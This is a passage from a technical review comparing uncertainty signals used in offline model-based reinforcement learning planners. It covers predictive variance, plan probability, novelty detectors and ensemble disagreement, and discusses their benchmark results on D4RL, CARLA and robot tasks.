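| Original beam search | Unused | Unused | |
| Shuffled portfolio | Shuffled among candidates at each step | Set to 0 | Random draws and a change in the width of the search |
| Variance portfolio | Real | Set to 0 | Information about individual plans |
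| Full portfolio | Real | Real | Variety among plans |

The comparison between real and shuffled variances is the most important one for judging whether variance is a proxy for distributional shift. If planners did better with the real variances, researchers would need a further test to find out why. They could measure the distance from each visited state to the nearest recorded one and check where falls began. If the real variances mainly prevented falls far from the data, that would support the shift hypothesis, whereas a benefit mainly in well-recorded states would suggest that planners were avoiding ordinary risk.

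Such an experiment would need more runs than either paper used. If scores varied as much as they did with the original search, an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 2 points would require about 100 runs of each version per dataset. The experiment should also include several independently trained models.

No independent replication of either planner is known as of December 2026. Elbaz and Salzman presented theirs in October 2025 at ECAI, a European conference on artificial intelligence. Later work, such as *RAMAC* (2026), also uses predicted outcomes to control risk. RAMAC learns a range of possible outcomes for each action and explicitly accounts for the worst of them, but it is a different method, so it does not test the portfolio planners' results.

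### The medium-expert results

On HalfCheetah's medium-expert data, Portfolio Beam Search scored 92.4 with a standard deviation of 9.5, while the original search scored 95.0 with a standard deviation of 0.8. Elbaz and Salzman changed the settings only for this dataset. They found that reducing both $\delta$ and $\alpha$ to 0.01 improved the score, though it stayed below the original search's.

A lower $\delta$ may have helped because a mixture of policies can cause a false alarm, where a strong penalty steers the agent away from familiar states that the medium policy and the expert share. Neither paper tests this explanation.

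Results on the other two robots, Hopper and Walker2d, are evidence against this as a general explanation. With $\delta = 1$, Portfolio Beam Search improved on the original search on the medium-expert data for both. This is 20 times the risk aversion that Wall Street Tree Search used on the same data with $\delta = 0.1$, because the two papers define $\delta$ differently. The false alarm may still occur on these robots, but the penalty may prevent enough falls to outweigh the harm. HalfCheetah runs do not end in a fall, so the penalty helps less there.

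The variance penalty was weak at $\delta = 0.01$, so it may not have caused the remaining loss. The search was also almost greedy at that setting, so it could have missed good plans. Wall Street Tree Search used about five times as much risk aversion on this dataset and scored 94.4, with a standard deviation of 1.2.

The high standard deviation could come from one bad run. If 29 runs had scored 94.1 and one had scored 42.1, the mean would be 92.4 and the standard deviation 9.5, as reported. Imitation scores close to 42 on HalfCheetah's medium data, so the agent could have switched to the medium policy's gait in that run. The individual scores would show whether one run scored this low.

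### Uncertain returns in traffic

*Uncertainty-Aware Decision Transformer for Stochastic Driving Environments* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2023) uses predicted return distributions for a different purpose. Its driving agent, UNREST, attributes uncertainty about returns to random events in traffic. UNREST builds on the Decision Transformer, a sequence model that takes a target return and predicts an action that should achieve it. Choosing actions this way can make an agent overconfident. If a risky turn once earned a high return because another driver happened to brake, the model may learn to associate the turn with high returns.

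UNREST measures how much each new state changes the predicted return. It trains two transformers, each followed by an ensemble of five networks. The first transformer predicts the return from the history $h_t$ of earlier states and actions, and the other also receives the new state $s_t$. The uncertainty score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions:

$$u_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(R_t \mid h_t, s_t)\,\|\,p(R_t \mid h_t)\big).$$

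For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, this equals the squared difference of their means divided by $2\sigma^2$. Suppose $\sigma$ is 10 and a traffic light turning red lowers the expected return from 60 to 30. The score is then $30^2/200 = 4.5$, above the threshold of 3 that Li and colleagues use. If the new state leaves the prediction unchanged, the score is 0, however wide the prediction is. A portfolio planner would penalise a wide prediction, so the two approaches can give opposite results for the same state.

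UNREST uses the score to divide the recorded drives into certain and uncertain parts. In a certain part, the model learns to pursue the return up to the next uncertain moment instead of the return for the whole drive. In an uncertain part, it receives no target and imitates the recorded driver. UNREST shortens the target because random events accumulate, which Li and colleagues found made predicted returns more uncertain over 1,000 steps than over 100. The portfolio planners have the same problem, since most of their penalty comes from the reward-to-go, which covers the rest of the run.

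The tests used CARLA, a driving simulator, and 30 hours of data from its rule-based autopilot. The table shows results in a town from the training data and in a new town, averaged over three random seeds. The driving score combines measures such as safety and efficiency. SPLT is an earlier method that plans for the worst predicted behaviour of other traffic.

| Method | Driving score, training town | Driving score, new town | Route completed, training town (%) | Route completed, new town (%) |
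|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 55.2 | 47.6 | 82.6 | 81.8 |
| Trajectory Transformer | 58.3 | 54.8 | 78.4 | 77.0 |
| SPLT | 57.8 | 56.4 | 36.7 | 48.2 |
| UNREST | 63.5 | 62.9 | 83.8 | 90.0 |
| Autopilot | 74.0 | 75.3 | 84.2 | 95.8 |

UNREST beat the best competing method by 5.2 points in the training town and 6.5 in the new one. These leads come from only three seeds and are between 1.5 and 2 times their standard errors. SPLT committed the fewest infractions, but it often stood still and completed less than half of its routes. The Trajectory Transformer drove aggressively and sometimes hit the car in front after misjudging its speed.

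Li and colleagues also tested what the uncertainty score contributes by dividing the drives every 100 steps instead of using it. The driving score fell to 59.2 in the training town and 58.5 in the new one. This suggests that most of UNREST's lead over the Trajectory Transformer in the training town depends on where it divides the drives. The portfolio papers contain no comparable test of their variance.

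The score measures randomness in traffic but is poorly suited to detecting distributional shift. During a drive, UNREST finds the five recorded states most similar to the current one and averages their scores. The average does not account for how similar those states are, so a state unlike anything in the data can receive a low score from distant neighbours.

On the nine standard D4RL locomotion datasets, where the physics is deterministic, UNREST averaged 73.0 and the Trajectory Transformer 78.9. Li and colleagues attribute UNREST's lower score to dividing the runs unnecessarily. On three versions of the tasks with added randomness, UNREST averaged 96.0 and the Trajectory Transformer 89.6.

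## Benchmark results when planners use other warning signals

Instead of predictive variance, some planners use a plan's probability under the recorded data, the error of a separate novelty detector, or ensemble disagreement to judge whether to trust the plan. One recent method subtracts no penalty at all. No known study compares these signals with predictive variance in the same planner, so the evidence comes from each method's own tests.

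### The probability of the plan

A model that generates plans can also calculate how likely the behaviour policy was to produce each one. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Planning in a Compact Latent Action Space*, use this probability in the Trajectory Autoencoding Planner (TAP). An autoencoder compresses every three time steps into one of 512 codes, and its decoder turns the current state and a series of codes back into states, actions and rewards. A transformer learns how probable each code is, given the current state and the earlier codes. A plan of 15 steps is therefore a series of $M = 5$ codes, and a beam search looks for the series with the highest score:

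$$\sum_t \gamma^t \hat r_t + \gamma^T \hat R_T + \alpha \ln \min\big(p(z_1,\dots,z_M \mid s_1),\ \beta^M\big).$$

The first two terms are the predicted return. The last term is constant while the plan's probability is above the threshold $\beta^M$, so the planner ranks those plans by predicted return alone. Jiang and colleagues set $\alpha$ above the largest return, so the penalty for a plan whose probability is a third of the threshold is larger than any plan's return. This almost rules out such plans, whereas the portfolio planners trade variance against return gradually.

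The table shows how the threshold affects TAP's scores. The mean covers 12 D4RL datasets, including three for the four-legged Ant.

| $\beta$ | Mean score | Hopper, medium-replay | HalfCheetah, medium-expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 57.6 | 19.9 | 64.3 |
| 0.002 | 80.5 | 94.4 | 91.0 |
| 0.01 | 81.0 | 93.2 | 90.3 |
| 0.05 | 82.5 | 87.3 | 91.8 |
| 0.1 | 82.8 | 97.0 | 92.2 |
| 0.5 | 65.8 | 3.0 | 87.7 |

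At a threshold of 0.00001, the search almost never samples a plan below it, so the penalty has no effect and the planner picks some plans with high predicted returns and large errors. At 0.5, most plans fall below the threshold. The planner then chooses the most probable plan, which amounts to imitating the behaviour policy. Between 0.002 and 0.1, a fifty-fold range, the mean changes by only 2.3 points.

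The low score at 0.00001 weakens Janner and colleagues' argument that a planner needs no penalty if it samples actions from a model of the data. TAP samples its codes from such a model, yet it lost 25 points without an effective penalty. Sampling from the model also matters, because drawing codes uniformly instead lowered the average score by 37.9% even with the penalty.

The penalty adds almost no computation because the transformer already provides the probabilities. In Jiang and colleagues' timing tests, TAP chose an action within 0.05 seconds, while the Trajectory Transformer took 1.5 seconds on Hopper and 32 seconds on a robotic hand. On tasks with that hand, TAP averaged 51.9 and the Trajectory Transformer 20.1. On the nine locomotion datasets used for the portfolio planners, however, TAP averaged 74.8, about four points below the Trajectory Transformer.

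The probability of a plan indicates how often the behaviour policy would act this way from this state, while the variance of its return indicates how widely the resulting returns would spread. In the earlier example of a state shared by the medium and expert policies, a plan that follows either policy has a reasonable probability, so a probability threshold would accept it even though the variance of its return may be 925. Conversely, the threshold can reject an action that neither policy took, even if the model's predicted variance for its return is misleadingly low.

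A low probability does not necessarily mean that data are scarce. If a dataset contains 100,000 visits to similar states and the behaviour policy took some action in one visit out of 1,000, the model has 100 examples of an action with a probability of 0.001. Conversely, if a state was visited only once, the action taken there may have a probability near 1 based on a single example. Probability also falls when a policy divides its choices among many good actions, just as Johnson and colleagues' model gave a true statement about π a low probability because there were many other true statements.

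TAP's threshold also applies to the whole plan, so a plan can pass with one very unlikely code if its other codes are likely. With $\beta = 0.05$, a plan with four codes of probability 0.5 and one of probability 0.001 is still 200 times as probable as the threshold requires. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that TAP also does not separate randomness in the behaviour policy from randomness in the environment. They tested it on deterministic tasks and say it may not work on stochastic ones without modification.

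### Separate novelty detectors

A planner can instead use a second network trained only to recognise familiar inputs. *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (Jing and Boularias, 2025) adds one to DINO-WM, a world model that turns camera images into numerical features and predicts how actions will change them. The detector is a variational autoencoder, which compresses its input and then reconstructs it. It learns from the same images as the world model, so it should reconstruct unfamiliar states poorly.

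The planner samples series of actions, keeps those with the lowest cost, and samples again around them. The cost is

$$L = L_g + w \sum_i L_r(z_i),$$

where $L_g$ is the squared distance between the final predicted state and the goal, $L_r(z_i)$ is the reconstruction error of the $i$-th predicted state, and $w$ is the weight on novelty. Each predicted state requires one extra pass through the autoencoder.

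Jing and Boularias tested the method with a simulated robot arm that had to arrange granules, a rope or a cloth to match a goal image. They kept the training sets small, with 100 runs of random actions for the granules and the cloth and 1,000 for the rope. The table gives the distance between the final arrangement and the goal, averaged over five scenes, so lower is better.

| Material | No penalty | $w = 0.125$ | $w = 0.25$ | $w = 0.375$ | $w = 0.5$ |
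|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granules | 0.391 | 0.422 | 0.362 | 0.366 | 0.388 |
| Rope | 1.394 | 1.014 | 1.146 | 1.168 | 1.297 |
| Cloth | 9.228 | 7.401 | 5.372 | 8.246 | 6.109 |

The main results use the best weight for each task, which reduces the distance by 7%, 27% and 42%. A weight of 0.25 on every task would still reduce it by 7%, 18% and 42%. Eleven of the twelve penalised settings did better than no penalty, but five scenes is a small sample. The cloth results also fluctuate as the weight rises, which suggests considerable noise.

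Variation in later rewards does not affect this detector, so it avoids the false alarm in the mixed dataset. However, it checks only the predicted state, not the action. If the world model wrongly predicts a familiar state after an unfamiliar action, the reconstruction error stays low. This is a realistic concern because Kang and colleagues found that networks often revert to a default prediction on unfamiliar inputs.

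He, Yu and colleagues, in *Reliability-Guaranteed and Reward-Seeking Sequence Modeling for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, include the action. Their system, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, uses a transformer to generate extra training runs for other offline algorithms. It works backwards from recorded states and favours high rewards. At each step it calculates

$$\Gamma_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} w_i\, d_i,$$

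where $d_i$ is the distance between the real and the predicted dynamics at step $i$, and the $w_i$ are attention weights. He and colleagues call $\Gamma_t$ the cumulative reliability, although a higher value means a less reliable run. The system stops generating when $\Gamma_t$ exceeds a threshold $\alpha$. Until then, it subtracts $\beta\,\Gamma_t/\alpha$ from the reward.

The real dynamics are unknown, so in practice $d_i$ is the error of a variational autoencoder in reconstructing the state, action and next state. The threshold is the largest such error in the recorded data, multiplied by the sum of the weights so far. The system therefore compares the weighted average error with the largest recorded error. With equal weights, a run with four errors of 0.2 times the recorded maximum and one of 4 times the maximum would pass, because the average is 0.96 times the maximum.

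A theorem in the paper limits the gap between the learned policy and the best one to a constant times $\alpha\beta$. It assumes that the true distance between the dynamics is used, so it does not cover the reconstruction error used in practice. As printed, it also implies that the policy would be optimal with $\beta = 0$, so it cannot explain why a penalty should help.

On the three medium-replay datasets, adding the generated runs raised the score of IQL, a standard offline algorithm, from 96.8 to 108.3 (Hopper), 74.9 to 94.0 (Walker2d) and 45.1 to 100.0 (HalfCheetah). These gains combine the effects of backward generation, the search for high rewards and the reliability score. He and colleagues report that the reliability score itself improved IQL's performance and that $\beta = 1$ gave a good balance.

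They also tested the system on a week of food-delivery records from the Chinese city of Ankang, with about 80,000 records a day. The delivery platform requires a new scheduling policy to agree with recorded decisions between 65% and 90% of the time. The policy trained with the generated data met this requirement for all nine order counts listed, while policies trained with data from four rival methods did not. But a policy trained on the original records alone also met it every time, so the test shows only that the generated data did no harm by this measure.

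### Ensemble disagreement

Ensemble disagreement has the most direct theoretical link to missing data, because it estimates the between-model variance. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*, used it to train policies for two real walking robots, the four-legged ANYmal D and the humanoid Unitree G1. Their world model has one shared recurrent network with five output heads, which costs much less than five full models. Each head $b$ predicts a mean $\mu^b$ and a variance for the next observation. The penalised reward is

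$$\tilde r = r - \lambda\, \mathrm{Var}_b\big[\mu^b\big].$$

The policy learns entirely from 100-step runs simulated by the model, so planning happens during training and adds nothing to the robot's decision time.

In Li and colleagues' plotted predictions for ANYmal D, disagreement between the heads rose with the model's error over a simulated run, but the spread that the heads predicted stayed low. This is evidence against predictive variance as a warning signal, and it differs from Lu and colleagues' finding that learned variance tracked error almost as well as disagreement did. However, Li and colleagues report no correlation coefficient, and their spread describes observations rather than returns.

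The size of the penalty, set by $\lambda$, had a large effect. With $\lambda$ at 0.5 or below, the policy earned high rewards in imagination but collided or failed to walk under the real dynamics. A value of 1 worked well. At 2 or above, the robot stood still or barely moved. On the physical robots, values of 0.2, 1 and 2 led to the same three kinds of behaviour.

The table gives normalised scores on the physical ANYmal D. The first four policies each learned from a million recorded transitions, with different proportions from simulation and the real robot.

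| Policy | Score |
|---|---|
| All data simulated | 0.82 |
| 800,000 simulated, 200,000 real | 0.91 |
| 600,000 simulated, 400,000 real | 0.78 |
| 400,000 simulated, 600,000 real | 0.59 |
| Policy that collected the data | 0.79 |
| Policy trained online in a simulator | 0.88 |

Increasing the share of real data eventually lowered the score. Li and colleagues attribute this to the lack of variety in the real runs, which contained few falls or other risky events. A world model needs examples of failures to learn to predict them, and a penalty cannot provide those examples.

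Shared features may also limit the method. If the common network discards the signs that a motion is unfamiliar, all five heads receive the same misleading input and may make similar wrong predictions.

Ensembles usually improve predictions as well as supplying a penalty, so a higher score may have little to do with the penalty. *Acting in the Face of Uncertainty* (van Wolfswinkel, 2024), a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, addresses this problem. It uses Breakout from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, and a tree search that simulates 128 continuations before each move. Five separately trained networks predict the reward, and the search subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation of their predictions.

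The thesis compares this with two alternatives. The first, Monte Carlo dropout, makes ten predictions with one network, switching off a random 1% or 5% of its neurons each time, and measures how much the predictions vary. The second counts how often each state and action occurs in the data. The scores below are averages over three training runs.

| Method | Score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 6.28 | 0.44 |
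| Ensemble penalty | 10.59 | 1.58 |
| Ban on rare states and actions | 9.89 | 0.57 |
| Monte Carlo dropout penalty | 5.61 | 0.34 |

The ensemble's lead over no penalty is about 2.6 times its standard error. The ensemble improved the score only when the search applied the penalty, so better predictions do not explain the gain. The result uses the best of several penalty sizes, and a heavy penalty reduced the score to 0.

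Dropout generally did not help, although it did better than the baseline on some datasets. Using it to get varied predictions from one network takes less compute than training several networks separately, but is not necessarily a substitute. Van Wolfswinkel suggests that dropout approximates epistemic uncertainty poorly and also notes that switching off neurons makes the predictions themselves worse.

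A gradual penalty of $\beta/\sqrt{\text{count}}$ did not improve the score, even though counts measure familiarity directly. Only an outright ban on rare states and actions helped. To obtain the counts, the search looked up true states in the real game, which an offline agent could not do. In the thesis's comparison of datasets that differed in how randomly the recorded player acted, the ban scored best only on the data with no random actions. On the other datasets, the ensemble did best and the ban lowered scores sharply, probably because the model was accurate in many states it had never seen. These comparisons used one trained model per dataset, but they agree with Lu and colleagues' observation that model error does not always increase with distance from the data.

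World models that predict a distribution over reward bins could in principle use that distribution as their uncertainty score. *M³* (Cohen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent model of this kind that uses only the distribution's mean and gets epistemic uncertainty from four extra heads that predict the next observation. The uncertainty score is the entropy of the heads' averaged prediction minus the average of their entropies, the same measure of disagreement that appears in Mukhoti and colleagues' argument about ensembles.

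M³ learns by interacting with its environment, so it adds this score to the reward, rather than subtracting it, to encourage exploration. The width of its binned distribution is also hard to interpret because each training target is a bell curve spread over neighbouring bins, and Cohen and colleagues choose the curve's width in advance. Part of the predictive variance would therefore reflect the chosen width.

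### Planning without a penalty

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* argues that penalties can prevent an agent from discovering better behaviour. Its example is a 100-round game with two slot machines. The data include only plays of the first machine, which pays 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise. When an ensemble is trained on these data, its members' predictions differ about ten times as much for the second machine as for the first.

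Suppose the disagreement is $u$ for the first machine and $10u$ for the second, and the ensemble's mean prediction for the second is $m$. With a penalty of $\lambda$ times the disagreement, the agent always plays the first machine if

$$\lambda > \frac{m - 0.5}{9u}.$$

A large enough penalty therefore fixes the choice, however good the second machine really is.

The alternative agent remembers its results and trains across all the models in the ensemble. It learns to try the unfamiliar machine and then stay with the better one. If ten tries are enough to decide and the unfamiliar machine pays with probability 0.9, this agent earns about 90, which is 40 more than the cautious agent's 50. If the unfamiliar machine pays with probability 0.1, it earns about 46, which is 4 less than the cautious agent.

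Predictive variance behaves differently from disagreement in this game. For a reward of 0 or 1, the variance is $p(1-p)$, which is highest at $p = 0.5$. An accurate prediction for the familiar machine has this maximum variance of 0.25, and no prediction for the unfamiliar machine can exceed it, so a variance penalty could only push the agent towards the machine it has never seen.

The argument for curiosity depends on the agent being able to recover from its mistakes. A slot-machine player who loses on a new machine can go back to the first one, but a robot that falls may not get another try. The paper recommends restoring the penalty where safety is critical.

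Its full method, NEUBAY, trains 100 world models and a policy with memory. It subtracts nothing from the reward, but it uses ensemble disagreement as a warning signal by ending an imagined run when disagreement exceeds the highest level found in the recorded data. These runs often last 64 to 512 steps, much longer than in most earlier methods.

Long imagined runs help because they reduce the weight on a learned estimate of later reward, which tends to be too high without a penalty. The policy estimates future reward by adding up the $H$ rewards in an imagined run, plus $\gamma^H$ times the learned estimate of everything that follows. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the learned estimate's weight is 0.95 after 5 steps but only 0.08 after 256. When NEUBAY stopped runs earlier, at the 90th percentile of recorded disagreement instead of the maximum, its average score on 12 D4RL locomotion datasets fell from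 80.1 to 22.5.

The table shows the effect of adding a penalty to NEUBAY. The last two columns leave out tasks on which scores are zero.

| Penalty weight | D4RL locomotion | NeoRL locomotion | Robotic hand | Maze navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 64.7 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 | 33.7 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 | 34.2 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 | 38.1 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 | 34.1 | 12.0 |

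The comparison favours the version without a penalty, because the other settings were those that worked best with a penalty weight of 0. The averages also don't show the large differences between datasets. On Hopper's medium data, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8.

NEUBAY had the best average score on 7 of 33 datasets, with a statistically significant lead on three. It did well on low-quality data and on medium-quality data with fairly broad coverage, but was among the best methods on only 3 of 15 medium-quality datasets with narrow coverage. Removing the policy's memory lowered the D4RL locomotion average by only 4.3 points and slightly raised the NeoRL average. Learning during the run, which is central to the slot-machine argument, therefore explains little of NEUBAY's success at locomotion.

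On the nine datasets used for the portfolio planners, NEUBAY averages 96.2, compared with 82.4 for Portfolio Beam Search. VIPO, a recent method that does use a penalty, averages 100.8. The gap between NEUBAY and Portfolio Beam Search reflects much more than the choice of warning signal. NEUBAY trains new models and a new policy, while the portfolio planners reuse an existing model. Each NEUBAY run on HalfCheetah's medium-expert data takes about ten hours on one GPU. Its designers also tuned two settings per dataset by testing policies in the real environment, which someone with only recorded data could not do.

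### Avoiding both kinds of uncertainty

Rigter and colleagues take nearly the opposite position, that an agent should avoid a likely bad outcome whatever its cause. At each step of an imagined run, their method, 1R2R, samples several possible next states from an ensemble and makes the ones with low predicted value more likely. The policy therefore trains on worse outcomes than the ensemble would normally produce, and the method needs no separate penalty.

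The strength of this effect depends on a risk measure such as the conditional value at risk, which is the average over the worst share $q$ of outcomes. Suppose that each model predicts a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma_A$, that the models' means have standard deviation $\sigma_E$, and that value changes by $K$ per unit of state. The conditional value at risk is then below the mean by

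$$c_q\,|K|\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_E^2},$$

where $c_q$ is about 1.75 for the worst 10%. The two kinds of uncertainty count equally, and neither matters if it has no effect on value.

Unlike variance, the average of the worst 10% of outcomes does not penalise a plan for outcomes that are better than expected. Both plans in the earlier example have a variance of 0.36, but this average is 2 for the plan that might earn 4 and 0 for the plan that might earn nothing.

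Rigter and colleagues tested 1R2R on two tasks with real randomness. In one, the agent must exchange 100 units of a currency before a deadline while the rate fluctuates. In the other, it chooses doses of two HIV drugs whose effectiveness varies. They also tested a version with a single model, which is the closest published test of penalising the spread of one model's predictions.

| Version | Currency, worst 10% of runs | Currency, average | HIV, worst 10% of runs | HIV, average |
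|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 64.0 | 78.8 | 53.9 | 73.5 |
| Single model | 61.3 | 80.1 | 47.3 | 64.3 |
| Ensemble without risk aversion | 31.4 | 99.7 | 41.2 | 56.7 |

On the currency task, the single model protected against bad runs almost as well as the ensemble, but it averaged about 20 points less than the agent without risk aversion. On the HIV task, risk aversion came with better average and worst-case results, though these varied widely between training runs.

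The single model did much worse on some of the deterministic D4RL tasks, where the main danger is unfamiliar states. Its training became unstable on the random-policy data for Hopper and Walker2d, and it scored 45.8 on Hopper's medium-expert data, compared with 81.6 for the full method. Removing the ensemble also makes the predictions less accurate, so the missing warning signal may account for only part of the drop. Still, this is the pattern expected in theory if one model's spread mostly measures ordinary risk. The spread was nearly sufficient for handling a fluctuating exchange rate but unreliable where the danger came from gaps in the data.
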